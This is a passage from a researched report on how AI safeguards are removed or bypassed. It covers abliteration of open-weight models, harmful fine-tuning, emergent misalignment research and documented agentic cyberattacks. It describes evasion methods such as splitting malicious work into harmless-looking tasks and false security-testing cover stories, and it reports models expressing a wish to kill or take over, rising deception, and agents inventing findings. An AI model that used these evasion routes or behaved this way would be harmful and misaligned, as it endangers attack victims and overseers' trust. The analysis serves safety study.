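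The newspaper's test is good evidence that a journalist can now remove safeguards, which took a research team in 2023. It is weaker evidence of danger, because the newspaper reported only that the models answered, not that the answers would have worked. Toxicology references also publish lethal doses. The stories and the card-stealing code are stronger evidence of danger, because such output can itself be harmful or be a tool for causing harm.

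Google told the newspaper that abliteration is a known problem for all open models and that it evaluates its own models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, though a person close to the company said it assesses models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. GitHub, which hosts Heretic's code, said it bans content that directly supports attacks but allows code that people could misuse, because such code has educational value and helps security researchers.

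Weidmann defends the tool in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, arguing that a very small group of companies decides what AI may discuss and that powerful people will have unrestricted models whether or not others do. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, also sees legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and catching criminals.

### Counting the altered models

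Published counts of altered models differ by thousands, mostly because researchers searched for different things over different periods. They usually count *repositories*, which are pages on Hugging Face that normally hold one model or one version of a model.

| Source | Number | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Repositories with names, tags or descriptions that suggest weakened safeguards | To September 2025 |
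| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Original altered models, by any method | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | 8,164 | Compressed copies of altered models | Same |
| WXXI News | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated | 2026 |
| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | Over 3,500 | Models made with Heretic | Late 2025 to May 2026 |

The compressed copies explain much of the difference. Volunteers often *quantise* an altered model, which means storing each weight with less precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, and upload the result under their own accounts. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for each original. Three accounts had made 52 per cent of them. When one of those accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face, copies of its models remained elsewhere.

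Sokhansanj did not separate originals from copies, and he kept doubtful cases. His search terms also included "roleplay", which many people use for models they have adapted for fiction with no particular interest in refusals. 10a Labs discarded about 30 per cent of its search results as false matches, using a single pass by an AI classifier that nobody checked against human judgement. The figure of over 6,000 excludes models altered by fine-tuning alone. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched for altered models through their links with other models and datasets rather than by name. According to 10a Labs, it identified about 11,000.

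Weidmann's figure of 3,500 is close to the 3,471 originals only by coincidence. After Heretic's release, 10a Labs recorded about 338 originals per month, roughly 54 per cent of which used Heretic. At that pace, there would have been about 1,300 Heretic originals by May 2026, or about 4,400 repositories including copies. Weidmann's figure falls between these two, so he may have counted some of the copies. Some makers also don't state their method, which would make the estimate of 1,300 too low.

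The sources agree more closely on growth. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared, roughly a quarter of the rate afterward. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024, a tenth of the number WXXI News reported two years later. Sokhansanj noticed growth slowing in mid-2025, but his data ended about two months before Heretic appeared.

Weidmann also said that people had downloaded models made with Heretic 13 million times. Sokhansanj had counted 43.1 million downloads of altered models by September 2025, before any Heretic models existed, so the two totals do not overlap. Both totals can count the same user more than once, because Hugging Face records another download each time someone fetches a model for a new machine or a temporary cloud server. For comparison, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million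 downloads when Sokhansanj collected his data.

Some of these models are built into other software. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model and classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as plainly malicious. General chatbots made up the largest group, at 37 per cent. The number of applications began to grow in mid-2025, before Heretic was released, as Ollama, a program for running models at home, made altered models easier to install. Being able to install a model with one command seems to have mattered more to application builders than having more models to choose from.

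### Whether every model gives way

Alice ran a broader test of its own in April 2026, which its co-founder described in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). The company used Heretic on six models and gave each 110 dangerous prompts. The altered versions complied with 96 to 100 per cent of them. One model refused every prompt before the change and none afterwards. Orr concluded that the strength of the original safety training seemed to make no difference.

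The largest systematic test was *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tried nine ways of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with a 40-trial search for the most effective settings in each case. Seven were deliberate attacks, mostly forms of harmful fine-tuning, and the other two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. An automated judge scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

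A model can also score as harmful after losing most of its abilities. Without a limit on this loss, fine-tuning cut one Qwen model's accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test from 59 to 18 per cent. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted an attack only if the model kept at least nine-tenths of its original score on that test. Under this limit, the most effective attack on each model still produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

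University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) publicised the study in August 2026 and described the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models. None had more than 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models. Some were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Five were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering, but the hardening did little to stop these attacks. The study is therefore strong evidence about small models and weaker evidence about the largest ones. Hossain and colleagues also ran a shorter search on two larger models. Under the same kind of fine-tuning attack, a 70-billion-weight Llama scored 0.93, against 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart, and a 32-billion-weight Qwen scored 0.86, against 0.81.

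Young tested whether abliteration is becoming harder, as the developer of one removal method had claimed. He used several methods within Heretic on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He gave each method the same search budget and measured the share of 972 harmful prompts that the altered models still refused. With the methods that target a refusal direction, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older models. With a newer method that does not depend on a direction, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

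Only the increase in OLMo under the direction-based methods was clearly larger than chance variation between runs could explain. In the Gemma pair, the newer model seemed more resistant because it still refused many requests for malicious code, but it was less resistant than the older one on public sets of harmful prompts. The near-total compliance Orr found in six models therefore does not show that every model gives way equally, since the result can depend on the model, the method and the prompts. The refusals that remained in Young's test do not show that a model is safe either, because the test did only a fixed amount of searching and a determined user could continue.

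### The safety gap

A developer that tests only the finished model, refusals included, may learn little about what someone could do with an altered copy. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference the *safety gap*, and they estimated it for Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For each model, before and after they removed the safeguards, they calculated

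effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of the multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests it fulfils. The safety gap is the value after the safeguards are removed minus the value before.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55 per cent in the smallest model to about 85 per cent in the largest. Suppose, for illustration, that both models comply with 4 per cent of dangerous requests before their refusals are removed and 90 per cent afterwards. Their scores, accuracy multiplied by compliance, rise from 0.02 to 0.50 for the small model and from 0.03 to 0.77 for the large one. The two look almost equally safe with their refusals intact, but once these are removed the large model's score is about 50 per cent higher. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern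 in both families. The original models' scores mostly stayed low at every size, while the gap between them and the modified models grew with size.

The measure's designers acknowledge that it is only a proxy. It relies on the assumption that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions about the same field, but the model may be less accurate on the dangerous ones. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score about 0.25 by guessing. The growth in scores with model size is more informative than any single score. Whether a higher score means that a person could do more harm is a separate question about uplift, and answering it requires tests with people.

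### What size protects

There is little sign that refusals are harder to remove from larger models, although larger models are harder to handle. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five originals. On average, the originals complied with 19.2 per cent of the prompts and the altered models with 80.0 per cent. Size made little difference to how well the alteration worked, and some models with 14 billion weights complied as often as models with 70 billion.

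Larger models require costlier equipment. Dombrowski and colleagues used eight H100s, expensive processors that Nvidia makes for data centres. These were enough for models of up to about 300 billion weights. For the 405-billion-weight Llama, they had to fine-tune a compressed version with separate software, and they could not abliterate it. These limits came from their hardware and software, so a better-equipped group would not face them.

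Running the altered model also takes memory. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, the weights of an 8-billion-weight model take up about 16 gigabytes, and those of a 405-billion-weight model about 810 gigabytes. Quantising to half a byte per weight reduces these figures to roughly 4 and 200 gigabytes. Schwartz told WXXI News that anyone with a $400 laptop can now remove a model's refusals. These memory requirements make that plausible for small models but not for the largest. Most altered models are small, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion weights.

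The hardware and skill needed to alter a model are little protection once somebody offers the altered model as a service, because customers need neither. Abliteration.ai offers an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, through a browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. 10a Labs found that another company, Venice.ai, commissioned an altered Mistral model and sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. Volunteers have since published 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model for people to run themselves.

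Such services were rare until recently. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to hosted models. A company that hosts an altered model can monitor its customers and ban them. Abliteration.ai says its service is for security testing, and it offers customers a moderation layer for setting their own limits. At launch, however, it had no robust way to check who its customers were.

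## What customers can do with fine-tuning access

The provider of a fine-tuning service runs the training and hosts the altered model, so it has several chances to catch a problem. Nobody has those chances when a recipient fine-tunes a downloaded model.

### One job from account to use

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that wants a chatbot for secondary-school pupils. The company first needs an account that is allowed to run training jobs. The provider can check the customer's identity and past behaviour, but it cannot tell from these what the customer will upload next. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, only organisations that have fine-tuned before can now start a job. These organisations know the service, but they may still intend to misuse it.

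The company then uploads a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer it wants. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, according to its customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. In a second form of the service, described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies a program that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. There are then no target answers for a filter to check, so the provider would have to work out what behaviour the program rewards.

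The next step is screening the training data. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes its checks as of November 2025. Software searches the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. Malware and fraud have no category of their own. OpenAI seems to screen uploads too. Between August and October 2025, people on its customer forum complained that their files had been rejected as unsafe, in one case after the file had passed the company's public moderation tool.

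In 2023, OpenAI's filters missed even openly harmful training data. Qi and colleagues collected 100 such examples, each a harmful instruction with a harmful answer. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 per cent of the instructions and 21 per cent of the answers, and the screening on its fine-tuning service flagged none of the examples. When they used GPT-4 to judge the same examples against a usage policy, it gave all 100 the highest harm score. Better filters can therefore catch openly harmful data, but Qi and colleagues also showed that screening the data alone is not enough.

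During training, the provider can limit the settings and mix in its own examples of refusals. The usual measure of progress is little help because it tracks how closely the model imitates the customer's examples, not how the model would answer other questions.

The provider can then test the altered model. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company checks 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it if harmful answers exceed a rate that customers can't change. These tests can catch a change that no single training example revealed, but only if they cover it. OpenAI's categories don't include deceiving the user, for instance. Qi and colleagues trained one model that gave answers of the most harmful grade to 4.2 per cent of instructions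 in their standard test, but to 63.3 per cent under conditions the test did not include.

If the tutoring chatbot passes, the company receives an identifier that its software can use to call the model. Microsoft does not let customers download a fine-tuned model, though they have exclusive use of it and can delete it. OpenAI's programming interface stores answers for 30 days by default. The provider can therefore examine later use, though judging a user's purpose is as difficult as in any hosted service.

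### Weaker safeguards without ill intent

Qi and colleagues gave the first demonstration on both an open model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and a hosted one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies forbid. GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage of answers that received a 5 before and after fine-tuning.

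| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0 → 18.8 |

The starting values differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions for each dataset.

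Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Perhaps unsurprisingly, a model trained to give harmful answers then gives them. The last three rows matter more for an honest customer like the tutoring company, because Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct are ordinary datasets that many developers have used to make models more helpful.

Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model may lose part of its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Larger adjustments at each training step generally weakened safeguards more. Safeguards against requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among those that weakened most.

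Adding refusals to the training data partly reversed this. With 500 refusals mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, but with 1,000 it was 22.1 per cent. With 100 refusals alongside the 100 harmful examples, the rate fell from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. All of these are still well above the original model's rates.

The figures describe models from 2023 and measure how readily the models answered, not whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm. Harmless fine-tuning still weakens the safeguards of newer models, though the size of the effect varies with the test. Rim and colleagues reported in 2025 that it raised harmful response rates by 6.51 per cent in dense models, which use all their weights for every word.

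### Emergent misalignment

The models in those experiments became more likely to do what a user asked. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a different change after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world when asked about unrelated matters, although its training data contained nothing of the kind. They named this *emergent misalignment*. A control model trained on secure code did not show it.

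The misalignment rate depended on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was about 20 per cent on eight questions the original team selected afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Any fine-tuning can do some damage, so the secure-code version serves as a baseline. Both versions completed 240 unfinished sentences, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began with a betrayal by someone the speaker had trusted. In the completion by the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, the speaker ended the friendship, while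 the insecure-code version described hunting the person down with a gun.

GPT-4o again became misaligned, most of all in tests of deception, where the rate rose by 23.1 percentage points. Of the 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did in one run, and seven did in neither. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, while Qwen3-235B scored only 1.0 and 1.2 points lower.

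Both of those models have more than 200 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the strength of the effect. Squaring that figure suggests that size accounts for about 45 per cent of the variation between models. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with size. It used only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein used two, so chance differences between runs could have affected either result.

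The subject of the training data seems to matter at least as much. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which the same model, Qwen3-32B, showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42 per cent after training on medical data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three narrowly trained models on prompts outside their training subjects and found misalignment in 26.8 per cent of answers from the medical model, 34.5 per cent from the finance model and 27.3 per cent from the sports model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson that found rates well under 1 per cent in open-weight models. Dickson also found that a control condition, training on insecure code with an educational purpose, raised misalignment significantly above the original model's level.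 Part of the effect may therefore remain even when the training data gives an innocent reason for the flaws.

A single rate also doesn't show which kind of misbehaviour has increased. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, and that deception rose most consistently. The lack of a deception category in a provider's tests is therefore a serious gap.

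Schreiber and Goldstein think emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. They saved copies of the open-weight models at intervals and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, stopping early kept 75 and 87 per cent.

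This remedy is awkward to apply through a commercial service. OpenAI saves a copy of the model only after each full pass through the training data, and Schreiber and Goldstein trained for a single pass, so a customer following their method would have no earlier copy to use. With GPT-4o, they instead made each adjustment to the weights much smaller, which removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Both remedies help customers who want a safe model, but they do not stop those who want to remove the safeguards.

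### How harmless examples add up

A filter usually judges examples one at a time, but training combines their effects in the same weights. Changes that differ between examples tend to cancel out, while changes shared by most examples add up. A thousand polite answers to ordinary questions may contain nothing objectionable, but the model does what the user asks in every one. That shared pattern is one plausible reason why fine-tuning on a dataset like Alpaca weakens refusals.

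Fine-tuning on data without malicious content can also lead to emergent misalignment. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that a model trained on aesthetic preferences was misaligned in 54 of its 918 coherent answers to unrelated questions, or 5.88 per cent. The rate was 4.52 per cent for a model trained on scatological preferences. An earlier study found a rate of 4.01 per cent after training on openly misaligned code, so a filter that removed such code but passed the preference data would not have prevented emergent misalignment.

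A provider could try to judge the dataset as a whole, but it would have to predict what a particular model will learn from it, and the same data affects different models differently. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found a partial way to do this: a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before narrow fine-tuning, could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted this activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, which fits the idea that narrow training changes something the model uses in many contexts. For now, training the model and then testing it is a more direct check.

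### Compared with published weights

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting the release of weights is the wrong approach, because customers can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning services. Toh and Jain hold that the cases differ because a provider can detect an attack made through its service and revoke the customer's access, while the publisher of open weights can do neither.

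Qi and colleagues' results support Gomes to the extent that fine-tuning weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards at least as easily as Llama 2's. OpenAI's screening also missed the uploads, so detection is less certain than Toh and Jain suggest. But Toh and Jain are right about withdrawal. OpenAI will shut down its remaining fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026 as part of its routine retirement of old models, which Meta cannot do with Llama 2.

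### What OpenAI and Microsoft offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. Since 2 July it has also refused jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 its remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure when it published these dates.

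On 16 April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's first cut-off, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could train OpenAI's o4-mini model from more than 13 Azure regions at lower prices. Fine-tuning of OpenAI's models can therefore continue after OpenAI's own platform closes, and Microsoft's screening may matter more as customers move. Under its November 2025 terms, Microsoft does not store training data in connection with its safety evaluations and keeps only the verdict on whether a customer may deploy the model. This protects the customer's privacy but leaves less evidence for anyone who later investigates why an approved model caused harm.

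## How agentic tools are used in attacks

An agentic tool runs a model's answers as commands, and an attacker can use one to do much of the work of breaking into a computer network.

### From advice to operations

The user gives the tool a goal, such as finding out why a program crashes. The tool sends the model the goal and a list of actions the tool can perform, such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with one of those actions, and the tool performs it and sends the output back with the next request. This repeats until the task is finished or the user stops it.

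What the loop can do depends on what the user connects to it. The tool usually runs with the user's own permissions, so it can open any file the user can. It may require approval before each command, but users can often turn this off. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, let it log in to other systems. It can also call other programs, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to software. Saved notes and standing instructions let it resume a job days later.

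An agentic tool can carry out steps of an attack itself, so the attacker no longer has to act on a model's advice by hand. The tool can scan a network for weaknesses, use the results to choose what to try next, and do this on many networks at once. One copy of the model can also divide a job and pass the parts to other copies, called *sub-agents*.

Many of these steps are also routine in legitimate work. Companies pay *penetration testers* to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and the testers use much the same scanners and password crackers as criminals. Unlike criminals, the testers have the owner's permission, but a model usually cannot verify this. Programmers also have ordinary reasons to write code that logs in to a service or copies a database.

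Dividing an attack into small tasks further hides its purpose. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. The safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces across smaller sessions.

### Data extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for not releasing it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

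The criminal gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions and claimed in it that the work was security testing under official support contracts. The tool scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped with live break-ins and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft software. It then sorted the stolen records, analysed the victims' finances to set ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic says in one passage that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, but in another that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

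Anthropic gave no figure for the model's share of the work, and its descriptions of that share differ. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, the company wrote that humans had remained very much in the loop. Both could be true if the model did the work at every stage while a person directed it.

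Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier to flag this type of activity, and shared technical details with partners. It did not explain how it had found the operation or say whether any victim had paid. The instruction file and ransom note it published were simulations, so outsiders could not examine the originals.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which people did less of the work. The attackers were a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group was targeting roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

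The group built a framework around Claude Code and MCP that divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive testing. Most of the hacking tools were freely available, and most of the code the group wrote connected them to the model.

Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to take. People therefore contributed between about 1 and 14 per cent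 of the working time in these examples.

However, time is a poor measure of control. People chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attack, and approved the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data.

The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time the model had saved them.

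The cover story worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this account. Anthropic did not name any victims or publish technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. It did not give its evidence for blaming the Chinese state. It also did not say what the figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures, which could be commands, tasks or hours.

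A month earlier, OpenAI (2025) gave a more modest assessment of misuse of its own models, writing that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and do not gain new offensive abilities. The two accounts are largely compatible, because GTG-1002 also relied on familiar techniques. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the main change was that the group needed so few people to use them against many targets.

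### Malware that uses the victim's AI tools

An attacker can also use an AI tool that the victim has already installed. On 26 August 2025, attackers used npm, a public code registry, to publish malicious versions of Nx, a program that helps developers build software. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week.

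Installing a malicious version started a script that searched the computer for access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets. The script also looked for AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and used them to help find and steal data. It then posted what it found to public GitHub pages.

Attackers can use a coding agent that is already installed on a developer's machine. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* likens this to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted programs already on a machine. The agent is useful to them because it may have permission to read most of the developer's files. They need no account with the AI company, which sees only requests from a genuine customer.

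The malicious versions were available for just over five hours. The Stack reported hundreds of downloads, while Kurmi (2025) thought the attack might have exposed thousands of developers. Okta says the attackers stole thousands of credentials, which could have come from only hundreds of downloads because one computer may hold many. The amount stolen does not measure how much AI helped, since an ordinary script can find many secrets by searching for common file names.

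Other malware has its own access to a model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examines PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other resources it linked to the attacker. However, the program lets its operators replace its access keys remotely, so blocking one key would not necessarily stop it.

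### Intrusions reported in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares three of them with the two cases from 2025.

| Operation | Targets | Access reported | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion case (2025) | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | Several break-ins, no total given | Directed the operation |
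| GTG-1002 (2025) | About 30 organisations | A handful | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations | Email from at least eight | Chose targets and adjusted the automated work |
| GTG-10007, a group in China | About 50 organisations | Data or internal systems at three | Built tools and carried out some intrusions |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | 42 organisations and other entities | At least 14 | One person set the goals |

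Security companies study malicious programs and update their products to detect them, which forces attackers to write new programs. This had previously taken skilled labour on both sides. GTG-20006 automated the attackers' side with agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the code until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic argues that this could, "at least in theory", let attackers adapt faster than defenders can respond.

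GTG-10007 included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Its AI agents examined the software of network devices around the clock and found more than a dozen possible *zero-days*, weaknesses that the software's maker does not yet know about, in one month. The group confirmed several in a security product in its own laboratory, but the rest may not be real, since Claude had often overstated its findings for GTG-1002.

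Speed was more important for criminals that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to reach the data of about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the criminal copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations, with agents doing almost all of this work.

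The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen access keys. In one break-in, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic says such campaigns would previously have required a team. This is plausible, but it is the company's judgement, because nobody can observe what the same person would have achieved without Claude.

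Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

These operations are also unusual, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its earlier study covered a broader sample of 832 banned accounts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 per cent of them, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. This was the most common use, and it does not require an agent to carry out the attack. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question whether technical sophistication, or the number of techniques someone uses, is a good guide to the risk they pose.

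### How other developers' evidence compares

Google's May 2026 report gives some independent support for Anthropic's account. A group with suspected links to China used two agentic tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike kept a record of the target's systems and switched between scanning programs by itself, while Strix looked for weaknesses and tested them. Google did not say that the group broke in.

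Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit could bypass two-factor authentication on a popular administration tool, but only for someone who already had a valid password. The criminals planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit. Google did not think they had used Gemini. It inferred that AI was involved from the style of the code, which included long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These clues are reasonable, but they do not identify the model or show how much of the work it did.

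Google found that attackers mostly use models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. The eight case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence campaigns. OpenAI noted that the people behind these operations combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used several companies' models.

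The contrast with Anthropic's reports could exist because criminals use ChatGPT and Claude differently, or because the two companies look for and publish different kinds of cases. The number of cases in these reports therefore cannot show which company's model attackers misuse most.

### Research that could support biological weapons

Anthropic's September report also includes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The company said it knew of no other private company that had published such evidence. Most of the research involved planning, analysis and writing, with little sign of agents acting alone.

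In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that aimed to change how easily the chikungunya virus spreads and how well it escapes immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute. Anthropic linked the request to the platform for virologists that later regained access after a ban. The platform's developer then used Claude to write much of the code for software to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. The developer had described the software as a remedy for excessive refusals.

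Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given limited, mainly clerical help. In a third case, Anthropic's more capable Opus 5 model drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the application focused on weakening the virus.

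The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. The classifiers allowed most of that work by design, because they were meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. One researcher asked Claude to describe a toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports for a national programme. Such secrecy is a warning sign, but scientists also withhold details for commercial or political reasons.

The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates these cases. In three of the five, the classifiers did not block most of the work, although Anthropic later banned the accounts. The company withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, so outside experts cannot judge the projects. The cases are good evidence that researchers evade regional restrictions to get help with sensitive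 work, but weak evidence that any of them was building a weapon.

### What developers cannot observe

Outsiders have to take much of this record on trust. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media repeats Anthropic's claims without checking them. The complaint is partly fair, particularly because a report of dangerous uses also advertises a model's abilities, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. But the September report gives outsiders more to check than the account of GTG-1002 did, because it lists technical indicators for several operations. Microsoft had also described one of GTG-20006's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, two months before the report.

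A larger problem is that a developer can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. Anthropic's 832 accounts include only those it detected, so they may overrepresent careless users. One of the ShinyHunters-linked criminals, for example, exposed his server's address and the access keys for several of his messaging bots.

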